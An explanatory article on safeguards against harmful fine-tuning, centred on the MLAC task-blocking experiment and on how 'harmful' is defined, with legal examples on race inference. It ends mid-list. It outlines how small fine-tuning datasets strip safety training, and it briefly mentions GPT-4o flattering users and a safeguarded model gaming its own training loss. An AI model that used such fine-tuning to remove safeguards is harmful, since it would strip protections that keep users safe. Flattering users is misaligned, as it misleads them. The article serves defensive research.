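# How to define a harmful fine-tuning task so that a safeguard can block it and leave beneficial ones alone

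## What it takes to block harmful fine-tuning selectively

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model for a purpose that the model's maker wants to prevent, such as writing malware or copying an artist's style without permission. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or hinder it. People also fine-tune models for benign purposes, so a safeguard should be selective, which means hindering harmful tasks as much as possible and benign ones as little as possible. To be selective at all, it needs a definition of "harmful" in advance that a computer can use.

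### Pretrained models and the two settings

A pretrained model is a neural network that a developer has trained on a large, general dataset, often at great expense. The best-known kind are the language models behind chatbots; others classify or generate images. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller dataset to make it better at a particular task. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, each a prompt with the desired output, and recommends starting with 50.

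Attackers also need only small datasets. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 10 harmful examples and $0.20 in fees overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model then answered nearly any harmful request. That attack removed refusals the model had already learned. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) also includes a second kind of attack, in which the attacker trains the model further to improve a harmful skill.

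A defender's options against either depend on who runs the training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The developer controls everything before release but almost nothing afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that users can modify the model however they like, run it unmonitored, and share copies that nobody can recall. As an example, the paper describes how OpenAI rolled back a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

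A separate filter shipped with open weights does little, because a user can switch it off. The developer therefore has to build the safeguard into the weights, without seeing the attacker's data or training method. An early version, task blocking, trains a model before release so that fine-tuning it on a specified harmful task gains little over training from scratch. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a later and broader term, immunization, for making a model harder to fine-tune toward a target task while preserving its general abilities and its capacity to learn benign tasks. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any such protection, so the realistic aim is to make the attacker need more of both.

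In a fine-tuning service, the weights stay with the provider. Customers upload data, the provider trains the model, and customers then query it over the internet. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that customers choose the data but don't control the training procedure, while the provider can filter or alter the upload and train however it sees fit. The provider can also test the finished model. In *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for the GPT-4 family, Microsoft says it screens the upload for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and fails the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and withholds deployment if too many answers are harmful.

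The provider sees the data and the result, but not why the customer wants the model. Seeing the data also helps less than one might expect. Huang and colleagues consider accidental uploads of harmful examples more common than deliberate ones, since customers often cannot or do not inspect the data they have collected. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for this setting, assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples in an upload from the benign ones.

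The balance between the two settings may be shifting. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. If other providers do the same, more of the problem will involve open-weight models, where the defender sees the least of the fine-tuning.

### A task is not a use

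Machine learning has an exact notion of a task. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines it as three things: a space $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs, a space $\mathcal{Y}$ of admissible outputs, and a probability distribution $p$ over pairs $(x, y)$. In sentiment classification, $\mathcal{X}$ might be all English sentences and $\mathcal{Y}$ the two labels "positive" and "negative", while $p$ fixes how often each sentence turns up and with which label. To train a model with parameters $\theta$, one adds a loss function $\ell(x, y, \theta)$, which measures how far the model's prediction on $x$ lies from the desired output $y$, and looks for the parameters that minimise the expected loss

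$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\ell(x, y, \theta)].$$

Nobody has $p$ itself, only a finite number of examples drawn from it, so in practice training minimises the average loss over those.

This definition leaves out the user, their purpose, and the consequences of the use, which often fall on somebody else. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the example of a text-to-image model that modifies a picture of someone. The result can be part of an art piece if that person consented, or disinformation or harassment if they did not. The photograph, the instruction, the edited picture and the loss could all be identical in both cases. The two uses differ in consent, which is not part of $\mathcal{X}$, $\mathcal{Y}$, $p$ or $\ell$.

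One could try to write the context into the input. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a collection of test prompts, does something similar. Each set of prompts keeps the underlying task fixed and varies only the intent behind the request, from benign through ambiguous to malicious, so testers can check whether a model helps fully in the benign case and holds back in the others. This can work when the request contains evidence of intent, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model writes their own training examples and has no reason to include such evidence.

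For some tasks, the distinction between the task and how it is used hardly matters. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer who could block exactly that task would lose no beneficial uses. Selective blocking is harder when a task also has legitimate users.

### From a judgement to a training run

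Safeguards act on data and weights, so a defender has to turn a judgement about which uses are harmful into a training objective or a filter. Each step in this process can lose part of the original judgement. The defender first chooses a task to represent the harmful use, called the harmful task, and then collects examples of that task to form the harmful dataset, $D_H$. A benign dataset, $D_B$, represents the tasks the model should still learn. The defender then writes the objective or filter in terms of these datasets. A typical objective for a safeguard in the weights rewards a low loss on $D_B$ and a high loss on $D_H$, with the loss on $D_H$ measured after simulated fine-tuning.

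Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of harm is contentious and may favour some groups over others. The judgement that a use is harmful may also come too late, because a safeguard built before release covers only the harms that people had foreseen by then. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), who introduced task blocking in *Self-Destructing Models*, describe harmful uses that the models' creators had not foreseen. For example, somebody fine-tuned the open language model GPT-J on hateful posts from 4chan and set it to posting there.

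Even when the judgement about which uses are harmful is sound, the task chosen for blocking may not match the harmful use. Henderson and colleagues worry about governments using software to identify members of a persecuted group, and their experiment blocks a small language model from learning to identify gender while keeping it able to classify professions. They point out that a state could instead identify another feature that correlates closely with group identity and do the same damage. In that case, the blocked task is too narrow to prevent the harm. A blocked task can also be too broad, as it would be if a safeguard blocked all photo editing to prevent harassment.

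The dataset is a further approximation. A publisher who wants to stop an image model from imitating Van Gogh has to pick particular paintings of his to train against. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that any finite sample represents the harmful capability only in part, and that an attacker can collect a different one. They found that the protection from four published safeguards weakened substantially, and in some cases disappeared, when the attacker's data or methods differed from what the defender had planned for.

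The available data also affect what "harmful" means in practice. In 2024 Rosati and colleagues found that harmful question answering and toxic text were the two main types of harmful dataset with validated measures of harm. Data on fraud, for instance, were harder to find and risky to compile because they might help attackers. Work on fine-tuning services usually assumes that the provider has a set of harmful questions with harmful answers, and *Surgery* suggests public sources such as BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. In one demonstration, Huang and colleagues use BeaverTails for both the safety training data and the harmful examples in the upload, then score the outcome with a companion classifier, so "harmful" means roughly what is labelled harmful in BeaverTails. Using the same data and classifier across studies makes methods easier to compare, but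 the results are weak evidence for claims about harm in general.

A safeguard can also meet its training objective and still fail to block harmful fine-tuning. Some safeguards try to raise the condition number of the harmful loss, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature, because a high ratio tends to slow gradient descent, the standard training procedure. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker can still make fast progress if the harmful loss remains steep around the released weights, whatever the condition number.

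Much of the research starts with harm already defined. Henderson and colleagues assume that the harmful use is "known and defined", meaning that the developer has data that approximate it and decides which tasks to block according to the developer's own values. Rosati and colleagues adopt the working definition that "harm is defined by the defender", who also sets the threshold of acceptable harmfulness. These assumptions are sensible for studying a method, which needs a target, but they leave the definition to someone else. A technically perfect safeguard would still reproduce every mistake in that definition.

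Companies that run fine-tuning services can't postpone deciding what counts as harmful. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 safety categories on which the company tests each fine-tuned model. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail. Some of the category descriptions are concrete. For example, the "illicit" category would catch a phrase like "how to shoplift". But four of the descriptions, including those for "advice" and "propaganda", amount to material that violates OpenAI's policies, so a customer has to look elsewhere to learn what counts as harmful in those categories.

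### The two errors

A safeguard can err by blocking a benign adaptation or by letting a harmful one through. In a fine-tuning service, customers can at least see the first kind of error. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into steps for analysing them. The resulting model failed the safety checks. The customer then reran an earlier job that had passed, using the same dataset and settings, and the new model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. This is a single anecdote, but since the dataset and settings were unchanged, it points to a change on the provider's side.

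When a safeguard blocks fine-tuning on an open-weight model, the user gets no error message, and the model just learns badly. Rosati and colleagues treat the ability to fine-tune a protected model on harmless tasks as an optional requirement, but they warn that without it, there would be strong pressure from people who mean no harm to undo the safeguard. The tools they made to do this would presumably work equally well for attackers, so blocking too much harmless fine-tuning can end up allowing harmful fine-tuning.

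It is easy to block harmful fine-tuning or to allow beneficial fine-tuning if a safeguard doesn't have to do both. A provider that rejects every upload will never train a harmful model. A developer could also release a network with random weights. Task blocking aims to ensure that an attacker gains little over starting from scratch, and fine-tuning a random network is starting from scratch, so the attacker gains nothing. The network fully meets that aim but is useless. An ordinary unprotected model, by contrast, never gets in a benign user's way.

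A measure of resistance to attack means little without a measure of what the model can still do and learn. Casper and colleagues report that techniques that withstand several rounds of fine-tuning tend to cause major losses in the model's general knowledge and fluency. Safeguards for fine-tuning services must also combine resistance with usefulness, so *Antibody* (2026) aims to suppress learning from harmful examples while improving performance on the customer's own data.

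Between the extremes, a defender can often trade one error for the other, for example by moving a filter's threshold, and better data or a better objective may reduce both. Neither approach helps when a harmful and a benign use share the whole task, as they can with the edited photograph. A safeguard that responds only to the task will treat the artist and the harasser alike, so the defender has to block both or serve both.

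## The first experiment: blocking gender identification, keeping profession classification

Henderson and colleagues began with an easier case than the edited photograph, one where the harmful and benign tasks share inputs but have different answers. Both tasks start from a short professional biography. The benign task is to name the person's profession. The harmful task is to identify their gender, which the researchers treat as harmful for the demonstration. They presented the experiment at a workshop in 2022, and the full paper followed in 2023. The tasks are simple enough to show how the definition of "harmful" becomes data, a training objective and a test, and how it changes in the process.

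### The attacker's head start

Task blocking aims to ensure that an attacker does no better at gender classification with the released model than with a randomly initialised network, which has the same design but random parameters. The harmful task remains possible, since anyone with enough labelled biographies can train a gender classifier from scratch.

Henderson and colleagues measure the attacker's head start as *few-shot performance improvement*, where "few-shot" means that the attacker has only a few examples. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the released model, $\theta_r$ those of a random network, and $D_n$ the attacker's own dataset of $n$ examples. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can try, $f(\theta, D_n)$ is the model that comes out of procedure $f$, and $M$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy. Then

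$$E^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big).$$

The two maxima mean that the attacker uses whichever procedure in $\mathcal{F}$ works best from each starting point, so a larger $\mathcal{F}$ roughly corresponds to an attacker with more resources. Averaging over several values of $n$ gives an overall score, $E_{\text{data}}$. An ideal safeguard brings this score to zero or below for the harmful task.

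Suppose, for example, that an attacker with 50 biographies reaches 72% accuracy from an ordinary pretrained model and 60% from a random network, while an attacker with 200 biographies reaches 78% and 68%. Pretraining improves accuracy by 12 and 10 points, or 11 on average. Now suppose a safeguard lowers the pretrained model's results to 61% and 67%. The improvements become 1 and −1 points, which average to 0. The safeguard is perfect by this measure, which counts only what pretraining adds, even though the attacker with 200 biographies still reaches 67% accuracy.

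The average can also mislead. A safeguard that left attackers 10 points better off with 50 examples and 10 points worse off with 200 would also score 0, even though an attacker with 50 examples would still benefit. The comparison is also always with a random network, whereas a real attacker can often download another model that has no safeguard.

When data are cheap, even a random network may eventually learn the task, and the main benefit of pretraining is that it saves computation. For this case the authors define a second measure,

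$$E^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta_r, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p),$$

where $C$ is the computation an attacker needs to reach performance level $p$ from the given parameters. It could count arithmetic operations, training steps or hours. They left this version untested, so their results concern attackers who are short of data.

### Training against a simulated attack

The method is called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). Researchers normally use meta-learning to find starting parameters from which a network learns new tasks quickly, but MLAC uses it to find parameters from which the network learns one particular task badly.

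The network has a large body, which turns a biography into a list of numbers, and a small final layer called a head, which turns those numbers into an answer. There is one head for professions and another for gender. The harmful dataset $D_H$ consists of biographies with gender labels, and the benign dataset $D_B$ of biographies with profession labels. One round of training then goes as follows:

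1. The defender makes a temporary copy of the body, attaches the gender head, and fine-tunes both for $K$ steps on small batches from $D_H$. This is the inner loop, and it plays the part of the attacker.
2. The defender measures the gender loss $\ell_H^k$ that the copy has reached after each step $k$, on a separate batch from $D_H$.
3. The defender measures the profession loss $\ell_B$ of the original body on a batch from $D_B$.
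4. In the outer loop, the defender adjusts the original body so as to lower

$$\ell_B - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_H^k,$$

   which means a low loss on professions and a high loss on gender *after* fine-tuning.
5. The defender also improves the simulated attacker, changing the gender head's starting values and the attacker's learning rate so that the next attack reaches a lower loss. The profession head gets an ordinary update.

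The defender throws the fine-tuned copies away and starts the next round from the adjusted body. Only that body matters for release.

In step 4 of MLAC, the defender computes how a small change in the released parameters would alter the loss an attacker reaches several steps later, which requires differentiating through the whole simulated attack. Ordinary training computes only how a small change in the parameters would alter the current loss. Step 5 matters because a body that withstands a badly configured attack may still fail against a well-configured one.

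Without the profession loss, the defender could satisfy the objective by wrecking the network. But this loss protects only profession classification, because the objective includes no other benign task.

The gender term needs a correction too. With two possible answers, a model can have a high loss and still contain the information the defender wants to remove. The loss on one biography is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A model with no information about gender gives each label 50%, for a loss of $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. A model that gives the correct label only 1% has a loss of about 4.6, so an objective that rewards high loss scores it higher. But that model still contains almost all the information about gender, because an attacker can swap the two labels and be right 99% of the time.

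Henderson and colleagues therefore add a calibration step. Before counting the gender loss, they look for the linear adjustment of the model's two output scores that makes the correct labels most likely, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. The adjustment can reverse the scores, so the flipped model's loss falls from 4.6 to about 0.01 and the defender gains nothing by flipping. The coefficients can also all be zero, which gives a 50–50 guess and so caps the calibrated loss on a batch at 0.69. The defender can approach this cap only by leaving the simulated attacker with no useful information about gender.

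### The biographies and the attackers

The experiment used a dataset from *Bias in Bios* that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built to study gender bias in software that recognises people's occupations. They searched a public archive of web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse", and collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median biography is about 72 words long. The opening sentence supplies the occupation label, so they removed that sentence from the classifier's input.

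The experiment used BERT-tiny to save on computing costs. BERT-tiny is the smallest of 24 language models that Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) trained for *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, a study of how well pretraining works at small sizes. It has 2 layers and 4.4 million parameters, compared with 12 layers and 110 million parameters for the largest of the 24.

Henderson and colleagues ran MLAC for 50,000 outer steps and then attacked the resulting model. Each attacker received between 20 and 200 biographies and tried 50 times to fine-tune the model for gender identification. An automatic search chose the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and different samples.

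The experiment gave the attacker an advantage, since it could choose among the 50 attempts by checking each one against the entire evaluation set. An attacker with only 20 labelled biographies would have to hold some back for this or guess at the settings. This advantage makes a failed attack stronger evidence that the safeguard works, although every attacker in the experiment fine-tuned by gradient descent on biographies from the same collection.

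### Near-random gender identification

After fine-tuning, the MLAC model identified gender about as well as a randomly initialised network trained on the same few biographies, at every dataset size. "Near-random" therefore means close to that network's performance, which can be better than chance.

The most telling comparison is with ordinary adversarial censoring, which Edwards and Storkey introduced in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). They train a second network, the adversary, to predict a sensitive attribute from the numbers that the first network produces, and train the first network to make the adversary fail. They used this method to make decisions that do not depend on race or gender, and to remove surnames printed on pictures of faces. In the fairness application, one party prepares the censored numbers and another trains a predictor on them. The second party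 doesn't need to change the censoring network, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model changes that network itself.

Against such an attacker, adversarial censoring appeared to have no effect. MLAC with zero inner steps and no calibration is the same as adversarial censoring, so the difference between the two methods must come from the inner steps and the calibration. Calibration gave a mild improvement on average, but the number of inner steps mattered far more. Of the settings tested (0, 4 and 16), 16 brought the attacker's performance close to the random network's. Calibration may have helped so little because a real attacker trains the final layer anyway, and can learn to swap two labels in the process.

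Earlier work had already given reasons to distrust adversarial censoring. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to hide the likely race of a tweet's author from a network that judged whether the tweet was positive or negative. By the end of training, their adversary was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its output, using the adversary's design and the same data. The new classifier reached 56%, and almost 60% on tweets that had not been used in the censoring. The censoring had worked against the adversary used in training but had left some of the information in place. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers recovered it without modifying the network, which Henderson and colleagues' attackers could do.

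MLAC also trains against a particular kind of adversary. Simulating 16 steps of an attack was enough to resist attackers who took up to 1,000, which is encouraging. But these attackers had at most 200 biographies, so more steps mostly meant repeating the same ones. The result is therefore better evidence about attackers with little data than about attackers who train for many steps. More recent tests of other safeguards also give reason to doubt that the protection would last. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) classes MLAC among the safeguards that train against a short simulated attack. The paper did not test MLAC itself, but it reports attacks of up to 3,375 steps on six other safeguards, using four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, though in some the increase was small.

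The MLAC model could still classify professions, and did so better than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples. The paper notes that this is expected, because MLAC trains the model on professions throughout, while BERT-tiny has no earlier training on the task.

### Why the pronouns had to go

The experiment did not work on the original biographies because a randomly initialised model trained to identify gender passed 90% accuracy after 10 examples. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" and ran the experiment on the altered text.

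The 90% is less surprising given how De-Arteaga and colleagues made the labels. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography, reasoning that people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person. A classifier that looks for "she" and "he" therefore comes close to reproducing the labeling rule, and a network can learn such a rule without knowing English.

Task blocking fails here because few-shot improvement is measured relative to the random network. If that network already scores above 90%, even a pretrained model that never makes a mistake can add less than 10 points. A perfect safeguard would remove only those points, leaving the attacker with a classifier that is still more than 90% accurate. The experiment would have had almost no effect to measure, and the safeguard would hardly hinder a state looking for women in a set of biographies.

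Without pronouns, the clues to gender are weaker and spread across more words. De-Arteaga and colleagues had made a similar version of the data by deleting pronouns, first names and titles such as "Mrs". They trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, on 42,000 biographies balanced so that occupation didn't help predict gender. The simplest classifier, based only on which words occur in a biography, was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time. The network relied most on words like "women", "husband" and "mother". Many other words correlate weakly with gender, and De-Arteaga and colleagues judged that deleting them all would not be feasible.

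Pretraining helps a network use clues like these. If "husband" appears in two of a random network's 20 training biographies, the network gets little evidence about that word and learns nothing from it about "mother". A pretrained network already represents the two words in ways that reflect how people use them, so what it learns from one example can apply to many others. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a case of this. They trained an occupation classifier on biographies without pronouns, then ran it on biographies that contained "she". The classifier gave the word a lot of weight, although the word had not appeared in that training. They attributed this to the classifier's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, learned earlier from a large body of web text.

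First names may also have contributed. Henderson and colleagues mention replacing pronouns but not names. If the names stayed in, a model trained on a lot of English text would already have seen "Nancy" near "she" many times, whereas a randomly initialized network would have to learn the gender associated with each name separately.

Task blocking works by removing the advantage that pretraining gives an attacker, so it can work only on tasks where that advantage is real. Before choosing a harmful task to block, a defender should fine-tune both the unprotected model and a randomly initialized network on it, with as much data as an attacker is likely to have, and compare their performance. If the gap is small, changing the released weights will achieve little, however harmful the task is.

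This restriction excludes some simple classification tasks, but it matters less for many of the uses people fear from large language models. A few hundred examples will not teach a randomly initialised network to write a sentence, let alone working malware. Nearly all of the attacker's ability at such a task comes from pretraining, so a safeguard has much more to remove.

Making the pronouns neutral also changed the definition of the harmful task. The authors set out to block gender identification from biographies, but blocked it only in biographies with neutral pronouns. Ordinary English text has gendered pronouns, so a few lines of code that count "she" and "he" would get round the safeguard without any model. This doesn't weaken the experiment as a demonstration of a training method, and the altered data may even be a better match for the authors' wider concerns. They also mention states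 that want to identify people by religion or sexual orientation, which biographies rarely signal as often as pronouns signal gender. But anyone who takes the result as a working defence against gender identification would be relying on a definition that the authors adjusted so that the method could have an effect.

### One pair of tasks, one small model

In his 2023 article for Stanford HAI, Henderson himself said the experiment took place in a "constrained setting" and called the research area "extremely nascent". The most obvious constraint is the model's size. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports on an adaptation of MLAC to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 1,800 times as many parameters as BERT-tiny. The harmful task was also quite different. The model had to lose expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, as measured by multiple-choice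 questions, and resist fine-tuning meant to restore it.

The method did not carry over directly. A language model chooses its next word, or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of 128,256, and its loss has no upper limit. When the researchers simply rewarded a high loss after the simulated attack, training diverged across a variety of settings. They then capped the loss at the level of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, much as calibration had limited the loss with two labels. This gave a usable but much weaker model:

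| Domain | General knowledge, no safeguard | General knowledge, adapted MLAC | Hazardous knowledge after attack, no safeguard | Hazardous knowledge after attack, adapted MLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 49.1% | 70.5% | 50.6% |
| Chemistry | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 33.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 36.0% | 46.4% | 35.1% |

Guessing would score 25% on these questions. Attackers recovered little beyond that in chemistry and cybersecurity, but they got back to 50.6% in biology. The loss of general knowledge was severe in all three domains, and in cybersecurity the model's score ended up closer to guessing than to its original level. These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival method, so its researchers had less reason than MLAC's inventors to get the best out of MLAC. They also found a more basic problem with rewarding a high loss. The model learned to make the attacker's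 loss rise sharply over the first few steps and then let it fall. MLAC's outer loop averages the loss over all the simulated steps, so a huge value at the start can make up for low values at the end, even though the attacker cares only about the final loss.

The experiment is also limited because the defender knew exactly what the attacker wanted to do and had labelled data for it from the same collection that the attacker would use. Henderson and colleagues leave for future work whether the protection generalises to related datasets, and whether it holds against attackers who fine-tune by other means, such as inserting small new layers into the network. So even for gender identification, the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would hold for letters or social media posts.

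The experiment tested only one benign task, profession classification, and the defender had trained the model on it. The authors say that a safeguarded model should remain open to fine-tuning for desired tasks in general, but they leave that for later work too. This gap matters because MLAC's objective contains no term for other benign tasks, such as sorting biographies by language or finding the ones that mention a prize, so the training could have ruined the model for them without any penalty. Suppose it had destroyed everything BERT-tiny learned in pretraining and built a profession classifier in its place. An attacker might then find gender identification about as hard to train as it would be from a random network, while profession classification would still be excellent. The experiment produced both of these results, so only a third task could show whether MLAC had blocked gender identification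 selectively or destroyed what the model learned in pretraining.

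## When inferring a protected attribute is harmful and when it is legitimate

Gender is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic that law or ethics shields from certain uses, and the experiment counted any attempt to infer it from a biography as harmful. Henderson and colleagues chose the two tasks mainly as a demonstration, and say only that there "may be valid reasons" for preventing this kind of inference. But, citing earlier work, they also list race detection and the creation of neurotoxins as inherently harmful uses. If that were right, a developer could block race detection without asking who wanted it or why.

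### Why a developer might block it

The main worry is a government that persecutes a minority. Henderson and colleagues imagine a state that uses software to find people of a certain religion or sexual orientation. Official records may not list these traits, and people may have good reason to hide them, but their posts and letters can still contain clues. Software could search the writing of millions of people without their knowledge. The scenario is hypothetical, though the paper cites a 2017 letter in which technology experts opposed the US Department of Homeland Security's Extreme Vetting Initiative.

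*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, gives the more everyday example of someone being refused a service because of their presumed race.

In both examples the harm comes from what somebody does with the result. Other people infer the same attributes to find out whether a bank or an employer is discriminating.

### Estimating race to find discrimination

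In the United States, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, religion or sex, except on mortgage applications. This makes it harder for lenders to discriminate, but also means nobody has the records needed to check whether they do. A regulator who wants to know whether a car lender charges Black customers more has to estimate which customers are Black.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises consumer lending, published its way of doing this in 2014. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The method starts from a census list of 151,671 surnames. For each surname $s$, the list gives $p(r \mid s)$, the share of people with that name who belong to racial or ethnic group $r$. The census also gives $q(g \mid r)$, the share of group $r$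 that lives in area $g$, usually a small neighbourhood. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\, q(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(r' \mid s)\, q(g \mid r')}.$$

For example, 22.2% of Americans with the surname Smith are Black. California is home to 6.0% of the country's Black adults but 7.9% of its white adults and 27.8% of its Hispanic adults, so a Smith who lives there is less likely to be Black than a Smith elsewhere. The formula lowers the probability to 16.6%. It assumes that within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

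The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications, for which it had the applicants' reported race. One can add up the probabilities, so that two people with a 50% chance of being Black count as one Black applicant. One can also set a cut-off, such as 80%, and treat everybody above it as a member of the group. The CFPB's counts give these results:

| Group | Applicants who reported it | Estimate from adding up probabilities | Share of the group above the 80% cut-off | Share of those above the cut-off who reported another group |
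|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 88% | 3% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 39% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 65% | 13% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 73% | 15% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | 0.4% | 83% |

The CFPB adds up the probabilities, so it doesn't have to decide whether any particular applicant is Black. Someone who wanted a list of names could run the same calculation and change only the last step, applying the cut-off to each applicant's probability instead of adding the probabilities up. A list of Hispanic applicants made this way would miss about a third of them, and 87% of the people on it would be Hispanic.

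Errors of this size also matter for audits. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, a study of small-business lending, found that BISG's large errors for Black Americans made racial disparities in loan approval look 43% smaller than they were. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared several methods on 267,212 pandemic loans with self-reported race. All the methods that assign a race to each borrower overcounted white business owners and undercounted Black ones. The CFPB had overcounted Black applicants, but it studied different borrowers and added up probabilities instead of putting each person in their most probable group. In *Imputing Race*, BISG and two other methods also reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers in how often they used online lenders.

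Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez also found that the methods that are best at classifying individuals aren't always best at measuring gaps between groups. BIRDiE, which is designed only for measuring gaps, did well at measuring those among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. But a safeguard that blocked individual estimates to prevent the harmful task would also take away the input BIRDiE needs for the legitimate one, because BIRDiE works by adjusting individual probabilities, which in this study came from BISG.

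Audits also use gender inference. The CFPB estimates applicants' sex from their first names, using public data on baby names. De-Arteaga and colleagues built *Bias in Bios*, the dataset in the blocking experiment, to measure whether an occupation classifier works equally well for women and men. For each occupation, they compared the share of women the classifier recognised correctly with the share of men. If it recognised 70% of female surgeons and 80% of male ones, the gap would be 10 percentage points. To calculate this gap, they needed each person's gender, which they inferred from pronouns. The blocking experiment used these labels, which were inferred for a legitimate purpose, as its harmful dataset $D_H$.

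The legal demand for such audits can change quickly. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that from July 21, 2026 the CFPB's lending rules no longer recognise liability for practices that are neutral on their face but disproportionately harm a protected group. The agency had already stopped looking for such effects and turned to direct evidence of intentional discrimination, so it has much less reason to estimate race. But Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that the same kind of liability survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so lenders still have reason to run the analysis.

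### Where EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act bans one form of attribute inference and leaves many others alone. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban in Article 5(1)(g) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system, meaning that its purpose is to assign people to categories using their biometric data.
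3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. Its aim is to work out a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life.

The list of attributes is closed, and gender and age aren't on it. The data must also be biometric, meaning that they come from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as faces, voices, gait or typing rhythm. The guidelines discuss written text under a related ban, on emotion recognition at work and in schools. A system that infers emotions from what somebody wrote doesn't use biometric data, while one that infers them from how the person types does. The same definition applies to categorisation.

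Article 5(1)(g) does not cover inferring gender from a written biography, because gender is not a listed attribute and a biography is not biometric data. It doesn't cover inferring religion from a biography either, because religion is listed but the text is still not biometric. The ban therefore doesn't cover the harmful use that Henderson and colleagues describe, in which a state reads people's writing to find a religious minority. Other laws may still apply. The guidelines mention one from the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, which forbids profiling that results in discrimination on grounds such as race or religion. That rule applies based on the result of the profiling, so the state couldn't escape it by switching from photographs to text.

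Several uses of biometric data also fall outside the ban. Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets is exempt. One example in the guidelines, labelling data so that a hiring algorithm doesn't disadvantage members of an ethnic group, is close to a discrimination audit. Police may filter suspected child abuse images by age or gender to help identify victims. An online shop's try-on filter can fall outside the definition if it is only an accessory to the shop's main service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The ban also doesn't cover systems that categorise a whole group without analysing the individuals in it. If the ban doesn't apply to a system that uses biometric data to categorise people by sensitive attributes, the Act classes that system as high-risk, which brings further duties.

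A separate provision deals with audits. EU data protection law puts certain kinds of personal data, including those about race, religion and health, into special categories with extra protection. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and widened it. Companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems now have it too, as do providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process the data only where strictly necessary, and under six conditions:

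- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security protect the data.
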